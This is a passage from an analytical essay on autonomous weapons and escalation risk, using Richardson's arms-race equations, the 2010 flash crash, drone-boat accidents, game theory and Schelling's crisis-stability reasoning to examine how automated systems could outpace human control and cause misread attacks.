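The ratio also depends on what each side's sensors register. Suppose both governments order their systems to reply with exactly the force they receive. If each side's sensors overstate incoming attacks by 20 per cent, perhaps because they count decoys as missiles, *k* is 1.2. Data errors can therefore escalate a fight as well as start one.

This is a stripped-down relative of the arms-race equations that the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson developed in the first half of the twentieth century. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two countries, Richardson's equations are

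rate of change of *x* = *r*₁*y* − *c*₁*x* + *g*₁

rate of change of *y* = *r*₂*x* − *c*₂*y* + *g*₂

Each *r* measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, each *c* measures how much the burden of its own arms restrains it, and each *g* stands for grievances that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The race stabilises if *r*₁*r*₂ is less than *c*₁*c*₂ and escalates without limit if it is greater. Ignoring grievances, a country that has fully adjusted to its rival holds *r*/*c* times the rival's arms, so *r*/*c* corresponds to *k*. Richardson was describing budgets, which change over years and which legislatures can debate. Nobody debates the steps of an automatic exchange unless the designers have built in a stop.

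### What the model leaves out

The model includes the number of responses but not the time between them. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second takes ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres. If each side waited for the other's missiles to arrive before replying, twenty responses would take more than three hours, which is enough time for one government to telephone the other. The exchange would be faster if each side fired as soon as it detected a launch, so its pace depends on the rules each side chooses for firing as well as on physical limits.

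Ammunition also limits the escalation. If one unit of force is one missile, *k* is 1.2 and each side has 30 missiles, both will run out by the fourteenth response, having fired 60 missiles in total because of one false reading.

Thresholds can stop an exchange earlier. If A's system ignores anything smaller than 2, a false reading of size 1 triggers no shot, though A will also leave small real attacks unanswered. A rule against automatic replies has a stronger effect because it sets one side's ratio to zero, which makes the product of the two sides' ratios zero. If A fires at a phantom and hits B's patrol boat, B can end the automatic exchange on its own by absorbing the hit and leaving the next decision to people.

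The remaining omission could make matters worse, since *k* may rise during a crisis. Panter and Falcone examine American plans to put many of a fleet's sensors on uncrewed ships and keep many of its missiles on crewed ones. They expect the uncrewed ships to break down sooner. The fleet would then lose its view of the enemy faster than its ability to shoot, and commanders might feel pressure to fire while they can still see their targets. In ambiguous situations, commanders might also accept weaker evidence of an attack as grounds for self-defence.

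### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known real case of automated systems amplifying each other's actions is a flash crash in the American stock market. Writers on military AI adapted the term "flash war" from it to describe a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. Leys wrote in 2020 that no such conflict was known to have occurred, and none seems to have come to light since. The argument that one could happen therefore relies heavily on the market crash.

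On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by staff of the two federal market regulators. Later accounts sometimes combine the two falls. For example, *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, gives a drop of more than 9 per cent in five minutes.

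The inquiry traced the sudden fall to a large sale in a nervous market. At 2.32 p.m. an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. An earlier sale of this size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

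High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. This drove up trading volume, and the asset manager's program responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of total volume, but together added only about 200 to their holdings. The program's designers had assumed that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers, which was not true during those seconds.

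The response-ratio model gives a rough idea of how this feedback works. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades in the next minute as firms pass it along. The program then sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts in response. With five trades per contract, the ratio is 0.45 and the effect dies away, but above eleven the ratio exceeds 1 and the effect grows. Real trading volume had many other sources, so the actual ratio is unknown.

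At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. SEC (2010), a set of slides with preliminary findings, also dates the start of the rebound to this pause. Individual shares were slower to recover. Many firms' systems had shut themselves off because of the wild prices, which removed buyers, and some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments before.

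### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), the owner of the Chicago exchange, disputed the role of the large sale. It argued that the order was a genuine hedge, meaning insurance against losses elsewhere, and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was being carried out. These figures are a weaker defence than they appear because the inquiry found that passing contracts back and forth had inflated the volume. Trading was also concentrated around the crash, with 28 per cent of the day's E-mini trading taking place in the hour that included it, according to the company chairman's testimony to the US Senate (Duffy, 2010).

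The high-frequency firms' share of the blame is also uncertain. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes their algorithms as the primary drivers, which goes further than the official report. *The Flash Crash*, a study of individual trade records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the previous three days. It attributes the crash to a large, brief imbalance between sellers and buyers, which ended when longer-term buyers stepped in. Bart Chilton, one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit."

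If the trade-record study is right, the same algorithms had traded alongside each other for at least three days without a crash, and their ordinary behaviour contributed to one only when conditions became unusual. For military planners this is more worrying than a software bug, because opposing patrols could pass each other safely for months and still react badly on the first day of a crisis.

Deliberate deception may have contributed to the crash. Scharre notes that American prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with manipulating the market that day. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders' programs would register false selling pressure. This method closely resembles planting a false track on a rival's radar. A senior enforcement official called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash.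 The trader pleaded guilty the following year, but how much he contributed remains disputed.

### How far the comparison with war holds

The crash supports the premises about inputs and interaction fairly well. A measurement no longer indicated what the designers had assumed, someone was feeding false signals into the market, and programs that worked well alone made each other's behaviour worse. Human judgement was not a simple remedy, because investors who sold in alarm or stopped buying deepened the fall.

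The comparison with finance is weaker on how such an episode ends. An exchange can stop everybody's trading at once, while in war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, make the same point and infer that the consequences could be worse than in finance. Market safeguards have improved since 2010. American rules now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent. A review by the MWCB Working Group found that the halts of March 2020 appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Safeguards do not prevent every disturbance, however, and Scharre reports that exchanges tripped more than 1,000 circuit breakers on one day in August 2015.

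The five-second trading pause in 2010 covered only part of the market. CME Group, which had authority over E-mini futures but not over shares, stresses that the E-mini stopped falling at that moment while share prices kept dropping steeply. In a fight between two states, either side can end an automatic exchange of fire by pausing, because the exchange needs both sides to continue. But neither government may dare to pause first, since each has to consider that the other's fire may be a planned attack, which a pause would only help. The lack of an outside authority that could pause both sides matters most in that situation.

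Stock exchanges could also undo the worst of the damage by cancelling trades, and shares regained most of their value the same afternoon. Missile strikes can't be undone, so even if an exchange of fire lasted only as long as the crash and stopped by itself, it would still leave sailors dead and two governments deciding how to respond.

Other differences make war less prone than trading to runaway exchanges. A trading firm can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times, but a missile can be fired only once and takes time to reach its target. A trader who waits while prices fall usually loses money, whereas a state often loses little by waiting. A country with missiles on submarines or in hardened shelters will still have them after an attack, so its leaders gain little from replying within seconds. If they wait, they may learn from another sensor that the alarm was false.

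The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that escalation can work like a prisoner's dilemma, in which escalating is each side's best move even when both end up worse off. This holds when striking first can disarm the opponent. If both sides would keep most of their forces after a first strike, firing first gains much less, and a system that fires early was probably badly designed rather than forced to by the situation.

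### Cyber operations, electronic warfare and drones at close range

The market comparison fits best where responses are fast, cheap to repeat and mostly automatic. The times below are rough estimates for illustration.

| Kind of exchange | One response | Twenty responses | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cyber counterattack | Milliseconds to seconds | Under a minute | Prepared ways into the enemy's networks |
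| Jamming and counter-jamming | Milliseconds or less | Under a second | Transmitter power and free frequencies |
| Armed drones 100 metres apart | About 5 seconds | Under two minutes | Drones and ammunition |
| Cruise missiles over 150 kilometres | About 10 minutes | Over three hours | Missiles |

Cyber operations come closest on speed. Feldman and colleagues note that defensive software often reacts within milliseconds, while governments' procedures for answering physical attacks are too slow for cyberattacks. They expect this gap to push states towards always-on systems that respond by themselves. They also note that most academic work on cyber defence deals with detecting and blocking attacks. A purely defensive system never counterattacks, so its *k* is zero however fast it runs. The danger begins when a state authorises its software to strike back automatically, particularly since the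 software may blame the wrong attacker.

In electronic warfare, a radio that detects jamming may switch frequency or raise its power, and the jammer may do the same. This exchange can go on for many rounds without physically damaging anything, but it can cut a drone off from its operators or hide an aircraft's identification signal. The resulting data errors can lead another weapon to fire.

Drones at close range are the clearest physical case. Feldman and colleagues compare evenly matched AI weapons to two unarmed fighters who first circle and study each other, then exchange blows by trained reflex because stopping to think would leave them exposed. A person still has time to call a drone back during the first phase, but by the second, a drone whose software has mistaken a swerve for an attack may already have provoked a real one. Feldman and colleagues limit the comparison to opponents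 of similar strength because a weaker side would probably lose quickly, ending the exchange.

A skirmish between drones may also end within minutes, because each side has a limited number in the area. It can grow into a larger battle only by drawing in weapons from elsewhere, such as shore-based missiles or aircraft. If those weapons respond automatically to the loss of a drone, the two forces are tightly coupled across the whole region. If they need a commander's order, the automatic fighting ends when no drones are left.

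## Why control weakens when algorithms set the pace

The fifth premise is that autonomous weapons can act too fast for people to correct them. People can control a machine that reacts faster than they do, as long as they can stop it before it does too much harm. The premise therefore depends on how much harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it.

### Counting the wrong attacks

According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential depends on how much harm each attack does, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, its range, and how long people take to correct it. He advises armed forces to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type operating at once, because identical weapons probably share any software flaw.

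Suppose that an autonomous weapon starts to mistake some harmless object for a target. It fires every 5 seconds, and its supervisors need 60 seconds from the first wrong shot to stop it. In that time it can make 12 wrong attacks, but if it carries only 8 rounds, it will fire all 8 and stop. If 50 identical weapons meet the same trigger at once, they will make 400 wrong attacks. The general formula is

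wrong attacks = *n* × (the smaller of *m* and *T*/*s*)

where *n* is the number of weapons, *m* is the number of rounds each carries, *T* is the delay before correction and *s* is the time between shots, with *T*/*s* rounded up to a whole number. Multiplying the result by the average harm per attack gives the damage potential. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every weapon always has another wrong target within reach. All the figures here and in the table are illustrative.

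| Weapon | Wrong attacks by one weapon | Wrong attacks by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires every 5 seconds, ample ammunition | 12 | 600 |
| Fires every 5 seconds, 8 rounds | 8 | 400 |
| The same, but supervisors stop it after 20 seconds | 4 | 200 |
| Waits for approval, and the reviewer approves a wrong attack every 20 seconds for a minute | 3 | 150 |
| Waits for approval, and the reviewer refuses after one wrong attack | 1 | 50 |

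The eighth round leaves the weapon 35 seconds after the first, so cutting the delay from 60 seconds to 40 would not prevent any attacks. A compulsory one-minute pause after the first shot would give the supervisors time to step in and reduce the 400 attacks to 50.

When a weapon needs approval to fire, a reviewer who hesitates or suspects an error can stop it by withholding approval, whereas a supervisor has to get an order through to a weapon that is already firing. Automation bias reduces the advantage of requiring approval, because a reviewer who trusts the system's target label will keep approving.

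### The four parts of the delay

Before a supervisor can stop a weapon, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and transmit the order. If these steps took 20, 25, 10 and 5 seconds, a better radio link could save at most 5 of the 60 seconds.

People operating a complicated machine can notice a problem long before they understand it. When an oxygen tank exploded on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt. They and ground control still needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange instrument readings. In 2009, the pilots of Air France flight 447 recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they kept misinterpreting the aircraft's behaviour until it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre uses both cases to argue that supervisors may be slow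 to regain control of an autonomous system.

A supervisor can often order a weapon to cease fire without knowing what has gone wrong, whereas a pilot has to find the right action because an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Comparisons with pilots therefore make intervening look harder than it is for many weapons. But an immediate order to cease fire is unsafe when the weapon is defending a ship, because the attack may be real, so the supervisor has to work out what is happening first.

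People can also act very quickly when they have a clear picture and direct control. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were using an infrared image from a weapon's nose to steer it towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the image sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. All four steps took about nine seconds, though the officer was already steering and had only one weapon to watch.

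Some very fast defences also require human approval. The American C-RAM system protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Computers track the incoming round, aim the gun and block off the airspace around friendly aircraft. An operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. The operator can do this quickly because the computers leave only these two narrow checks.

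C-RAM shows that seconds can be enough for human control, but they may not always be. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries had defensive systems in 2016 that could fire without waiting for human approval, because a mass attack could overwhelm the operators. He compares this to chess, where teams of people and computers could beat computers alone if they had enough time. With only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the human player added nothing and could introduce mistakes. Scharre expected that people would need more time to contribute as computers improved.

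### The runaway Navy boat

Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that people find it harder to detect and correct errors as integrated systems get faster. One of her examples is a US Navy test in which a drone boat capsized a tugboat after three minutes outside human control. The accident happened, but the more direct accounts are less clear about the role of speed.

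According to a Navy statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California on 23 June 2025 when the uncrewed boat received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. The statement did not give the time between the command and the capsizing, and Navy spokespeople did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* later attributed the command to a person taking part in the test.

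The three-minute figure comes from *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. In Manson's account, an operator on the dock accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. The software then had to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects while a line still connected it to the towboat. The boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, then turned back towards the captain in the water. Another captain steered his own boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up. The three minutes run from the start of the malfunction to the rescue, so the towboat capsized in less time than that.

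Everyone nearby noticed the problem at once, but the captain had no way to carry out the last of the four steps, taking control of the drone. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. The accident is good evidence about missing controls but weak evidence about machine speed, because a jammed throttle on an ordinary speedboat might have had much the same result.

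A second accident a few weeks later better illustrates what can happen when people are slow to understand a problem. Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled during another test off California, and that another boat ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved a combination of software failures and human error.

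A nearby observer is not always enough either. In August 2024, an autonomous boat hit a rowing boat in Baltimore, and the rower jumped into the river just before the collision. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, a reduced crew was observing from a separate vessel, and the test required the boat's anti-collision system to be off.

### Why both sides may delegate

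Governments could avoid much of this risk by requiring a person to approve each attack. Suppose countries A and B would both prefer slower combat in which people approve every attack, but either would gain an advantage by being faster than the other. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first in each pair and higher numbers better.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates to the weapons |
|---|---|---|
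| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates to the weapons** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping approval. Delegating is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both delegate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept human approval.

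*The Prisoner's Dilemma of AI Militarism* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, applies this idea to autonomous weapons. It argues that all states would be better off limiting them, but "no one trusts the others to do so first". However, a lack of trust is the problem in a different game, because in a prisoner's dilemma A gains by delegating even if it is certain that B will not.

Trust matters if delegating alone is worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because the danger of starting an unwanted war outweighs an advantage of a few seconds. Changing each 4 in the table to a 2 represents this case, which game theorists call a stag hunt. A now does best by making the same choice as B, whether that is keeping human approval or delegating. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are therefore both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. With these numbers, A should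 keep human approval if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar distinction between building nuclear weapons and using them. Building them may be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that gets them first can take something from its rival. Using them against a rival that can retaliate is closer to a stag hunt. Autonomous weapons might work the same way. A navy may feel it has to build a mode in which its missiles fire without approval, yet prefer to leave that mode off as long as the other navy does.

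Restraint can also last in a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides meet repeatedly. With the payoffs in the table, A gains 1 by delegating first, but then loses 1 in every later encounter if B responds by delegating permanently. A does at least as well by not delegating if it values each encounter at least half as much as the one before. But B can only respond if it finds out that A has delegated, and delegating may change only one software setting, which nobody outside A's navy can see.

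Which game applies depends on the military situation. The prisoner's dilemma is plausible when two warships are within seconds of each other's missiles, because the faster one may win outright. For patrols during a crisis, when neither government wants to fight, the stag hunt seems more realistic. Officials convinced that a rival will delegate may then delegate too, producing the outcome they fear. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) makes the related argument that, although there is no AI arms race, the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

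### Jamming and weapons that cannot be recalled

A government that wants humans to keep approving attacks needs a working link to its weapons, and an enemy will try to jam that link. Someone therefore has to decide before launch what an uncrewed vehicle will do if it loses contact. Scharre describes a "fail-safe" setting, in which the vehicle attacks only targets people have already authorised and defends itself only by non-lethal means. In a "fail-dangerous" setting, it may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. In a "fail-deadly" setting, it may attack targets nobody has approved.

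Under the fail-deadly setting, jamming a supervised drone makes it fully autonomous. If B jams A's drones out of fear, it may cut them off from the person who would have told them to hold fire. A broken antenna could do the same.

Scharre doubts that attacking forces often need full autonomy. Jam-resistant radios have limited range and bandwidth, but they can carry a request for approval to a person in a nearby aircraft. The drawback is that this person has to be close to the fighting. He also thinks it would be strange for armed forces to cut the link deliberately to keep hackers out, since malicious software can still get in during maintenance and the owners would lose their chance to retake control.

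Commanders also need the link to end the fighting. Suppose A and B agree to a ceasefire at noon, but A can't reach the weapons it has already launched. A Harpy launched just before noon could still attack a radar at about 2.30 p.m., and a drone that can fly for 24 hours could attack until noon the next day.

Designers could make each weapon stop unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming the signal. If the weapon continues without a signal, jamming can prevent its owner from recalling it. A short time limit on each mission reduces the danger without removing this trade-off. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, with comparing an unresponsive weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands. Even if the weapon never fired, its owner might have to keep ships and aircraft away from it.

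There seems to be no publicly documented case of an autonomous weapon attacking after a ceasefire because it was out of contact. The closest comparison is human units that lose contact with their headquarters. In March 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said recent incidents in Oman were "not our choice". According to Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026), he said Iranian units had become somewhat isolated and were following general instructions given in advance.

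Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) disputes a similar claim by Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the United Arab Emirates on the first day, an attack the think tank considers too coordinated for isolated units. This is a good argument about the opening attack, but it doesn't show whether headquarters controlled the later strikes.

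### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran is the most prominent recent example of a very fast battle. At a briefing on 2 March 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces had struck "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours" (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). That is about one target every 86 seconds. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says that AI-assisted systems helped achieve this pace, but Caine did not credit AI in the remarks that Lopez reports.

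Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praised AI in a video later that month. He said it could cut work from hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that he did not identify the systems. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the host, Jon Bateman, likewise said AI was enabling strikes at unprecedented speed, and complained that the government would not explain what the systems do. Outsiders therefore cannot measure how much AI contributed.

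Advance planning probably accounts for much of the first day's total. Caine said that work on this set of targets had taken months, and in some cases years, and that the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets. Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so the second day may have added only about 250. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* reports nearly 2,000 after roughly 100 hours. The figures are rounded and may count targets differently, but the sharp drop after the first day suggests that forces were working through a list prepared before the war.

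It is also hard to tell from the pace how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or one day with seven desks staffed around the clock. Spending an hour on each would require about 42 desks. A military could therefore strike a thousand targets a day whether people considered each one carefully or approved it in seconds.

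This problem remains even if humans make the final decision, as Cooper states. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) argues that commanders and political leaders keep their formal authority, but AI changes how they exercise it by filtering the data and ranking its recommendations by confidence. If reviewers never see what the software has filtered out, they may not know which questions to ask.

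### Shots, battles and crises

The war with Iran also supports a strong objection to the fifth premise. President Trump gave the final order on the afternoon of 27 February, and the strikes began at 1.15 the next morning, Washington time. US forces had spent the previous 30 days moving into position to give him the option. The bombing was fast, but it followed a slow political decision. Fast weapons don't force leaders to decide quickly, and many crises leave them hours or days to investigate and talk.

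Automation might even give commanders more time. If software sorts in seconds the information that used to take analysts a day, they can use the time saved to question the result. The Belfer Center describes systems that look for passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack when they detect a risk. A ship whose automatic defences reliably stop incoming missiles also has less need to destroy the launcher immediately, so its captain can wait for orders and the government can ask what happened.

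This objection is right that automation can free up time for reflection, but commanders may use that time to strike more targets instead. In the Minab case, commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old records to move quickly. A government that fears a faster rival will also be reluctant to spend the extra time on reflection.

How much control weakens depends on whether the decision concerns a single shot, a battle or a crisis. The time scales below are rough estimates.

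| Level | Usual time scale | How people can keep control |
|---|---|---|
| A shot | Less than a second to minutes | By setting limits beforehand or approving the shot |
| A battle | Minutes to days | By stopping units between attacks |
| A crisis | Hours to weeks | By waiting, investigating and negotiating |

People routinely give up control over a shot once they fire it, as with an ordinary bullet. This is acceptable if they chose the target well or set narrow limits.

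The premise is most convincing for battles. In the earlier example, 50 weapons fired 400 rounds in 35 seconds, before their supervisors could finish the four steps. If the other side's systems respond automatically, the fighting can spread while the first side is still working out why its weapons fired. Physical battles slow down when forces have to reload, refuel and bring up more weapons, which gives commanders a chance to regain control. Cyber operations lack most of these pauses.

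Governments are much less likely to lose control of a crisis through speed alone. The main exception is a warning of an attack that could kill their leaders or destroy their nuclear forces within minutes, as in Petrov's case. Otherwise, governments can still refuse to escalate after the machines stop firing, but they may have to decide without reliable information about which side fired first.

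## How an unintended attack becomes a strategic miscalculation

Suppose that one of country A's autonomous drones, patrolling a disputed strait, sinks country B's patrol boat and kills twelve sailors, though nobody in A ordered the attack. The sixth premise is that B may misread the attack and escalate as a result. Human pilots and gunners have caused crises like this too, so supporting the premise requires some reason to think that autonomy makes an attack harder to interpret.

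### Escalation and miscalculation

The RAND study *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. It distinguishes three ways escalation can happen. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What happens | Example with autonomous weapons | What reduces the risk |
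|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A government knowingly crosses a threshold | A orders its drones to sink B's patrol boats | Deterrence |
| Inadvertent | A government acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory | A sends drones to follow B's submarines, and B fears that A is about to destroy its nuclear missiles | Learning and explaining where each side's thresholds lie |
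| Accidental | An event that no leader ordered or intended crosses a threshold | A's drone mistakes a patrol boat for a missile boat and sinks it | Reliable equipment, clear orders and good training |

Accidental escalation also includes attacks that soldiers carry out on purpose but against their leaders' wishes, because they misunderstood or ignored their orders. Morgan and colleagues note that preparations meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, while steps to reassure the enemy may suggest a reluctance to fight.

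A strategic miscalculation is a decision that rests on a false belief, so it can occur with any of the three kinds or with none of them. If B knows that a software fault sank its boat and retaliates anyway to satisfy an angry public, it escalates deliberately without miscalculating. B does miscalculate if it retaliates because it wrongly believes that A's president ordered the attack. It can also miscalculate by mistaking a planned attack for an accident and leaving its fleet exposed to the next one.

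### What the attacked government has to find out

B needs to establish what happened, who did it, whether anyone ordered it, and whether more attacks will follow. It may have only a few hours before its public and its admirals expect a response.

The survivors may have seen an explosion without seeing its cause, so a missile, a mine and a ramming drone could all seem possible at first. A's drone may have recorded its position, its camera images and the label it gave the boat. If the classifier made the mistake, an investigator could recognise a patrol boat in the images, but the records would help much less if someone had spoofed the drone's navigation, because the log would contain the same false position. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Kunertova (2026) warns that complex AI-enabled systems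 make it hard to distinguish foreign interference from a system failure.

Investigators often identify an attacker by capturing a pilot or tracing a radio signal. A fully autonomous drone has no pilot and may send no signals, and its parts may be on general sale, like the Nvidia computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. Even if B finds A's markings on the wreckage, it has to consider whether a third country copied them to start a catalytic conflict. Radar tracks of the drone's route and intelligence about its launch site could show who launched it, but B may not have them.

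Finding out whether anyone ordered the attack is even harder. A may say the drone attacked without orders, which could be true, false or impossible to prove. A could publish the drone's logs, but B would suspect A had edited them. Genuine logs would also reveal what makes A's drones fire, which B could exploit later. A itself may not know why the drone fired, because engineers often can't explain why a machine-learning model gave an object a particular label.

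The question may not have a clear yes or no answer. A's leaders may not have ordered this attack, but someone in A chose to send armed drones into the strait with rules that allowed them to fire at anything resembling a missile boat. Morgan and colleagues describe policies that do not escalate a conflict directly but knowingly or unknowingly make an escalatory accident more likely. B could believe that nobody chose the target and still hold A's government responsible for taking the risk.

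The more likely A would be to deny a planned attack, the less its denial should reassure B. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A ordered the attack. If A would blame the machine after 90 per cent of genuine accidents and 60 per cent of planned attacks, the excuse should lower B's estimate only to 22 per cent. Suppose A also withdraws all its drones from the strait within an hour, in full view of B's radar. It would do this after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of planned attacks, because a government planning further attacks would rarely withdraw the weapons it needs for them. The withdrawal alone would lower B's estimate from 30 to 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but seeing A give up something useful will usually persuade B more than an explanation it can't check.

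The withdrawal would also help B judge whether more attacks will follow. If a human pilot had attacked by mistake, B could reasonably expect A's other pilots not to repeat the error that day. But identical drones may all share the fault, so a truthful explanation gives B a reason to fear the rest of them. B might then shoot down every drone within range, even if it doesn't believe A is hostile.

A's government may misread the event too. Its first information will come from the drone, and if the drone recorded the patrol boat as attacking, A's ministers may believe that B fired first. Each government would then regard its own response as self-defence and the other's explanation as a lie.

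### Why waiting can look dangerous

B could avoid many mistakes by waiting until it knows more, but a government that wants peace may be afraid to wait. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) explains why by imagining a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, if only because the burglar thinks the householder is about to shoot.

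A simple calculation shows when fear of this kind could lead B to attack. Suppose that B would suffer a loss of 100 if A struck first, a loss of 60 if B struck first, and no further loss if neither attacked. If B thinks that A will attack with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it should strike only if *p* is above 60 per cent. In general, it should strike if

*p* > (loss if B strikes first) / (loss if A strikes first)

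How sure B must be of an attack before striking first depends on how much it gains by going first. If B's forces would mostly survive a surprise attack, B might lose 95 by striking first and 100 by waiting and being attacked, so it should wait unless it is at least 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If A could destroy most of B's missiles in one blow, the losses might be 30 and 100, and B would need to be only 30 per cent sure. A situation has high crisis stability when neither side has much to gain by striking first, even in a tense confrontation.

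Schelling asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial danger. In a rough version, each side has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, plus a fraction *m* of its estimate of the other side's chance of attacking. If both estimate correctly, the chance of attack on each side is *p* = 0.05 + *mp*, which gives *p* = 0.05/(1 − *m*). This is 10 per cent when *m* is 0.5 and 50 per cent when *m* is 0.9. If an unexplained sinking then raised the initial 5 per cent to 8, the total at *m* = 0.9 would rise from 50 per cent to 80.

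This version probably exaggerates the danger, since a careful government would attack only once its suspicion passed the threshold, rather than becoming 3 per cent more likely to attack each time its rival looked slightly more nervous. If both sides are well below their thresholds and know it, neither has a reason to attack, and mutual fear does not escalate. The danger is greatest when forces are vulnerable, which lowers the thresholds, and a false alarm sharply raises one side's suspicion.

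An accidental attack can have both effects. B will probably put its defences on alert and accept weaker evidence of another attack. As Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given expenditure, making one mistake rarer generally makes the other more common. B therefore becomes more likely to have a false alarm, and A, which can observe the alert, may become more afraid of B.

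The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) is concerned about how these thresholds change when one side fields autonomous systems that could find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons. Such systems could lower the threshold for striking first even if they never malfunctioned. A drone that can only sink a patrol boat has much less effect on that threshold, because B would still have nearly all its forces after the attack. Schelling's logic should therefore favour waiting in most incidents at sea.

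### Three incidents that did not lead to war

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. China said the EP-3 had turned suddenly into the fighter. The American pilot said he had been flying straight and level on autopilot when the fighter, which had already made two close passes, hit his aircraft.

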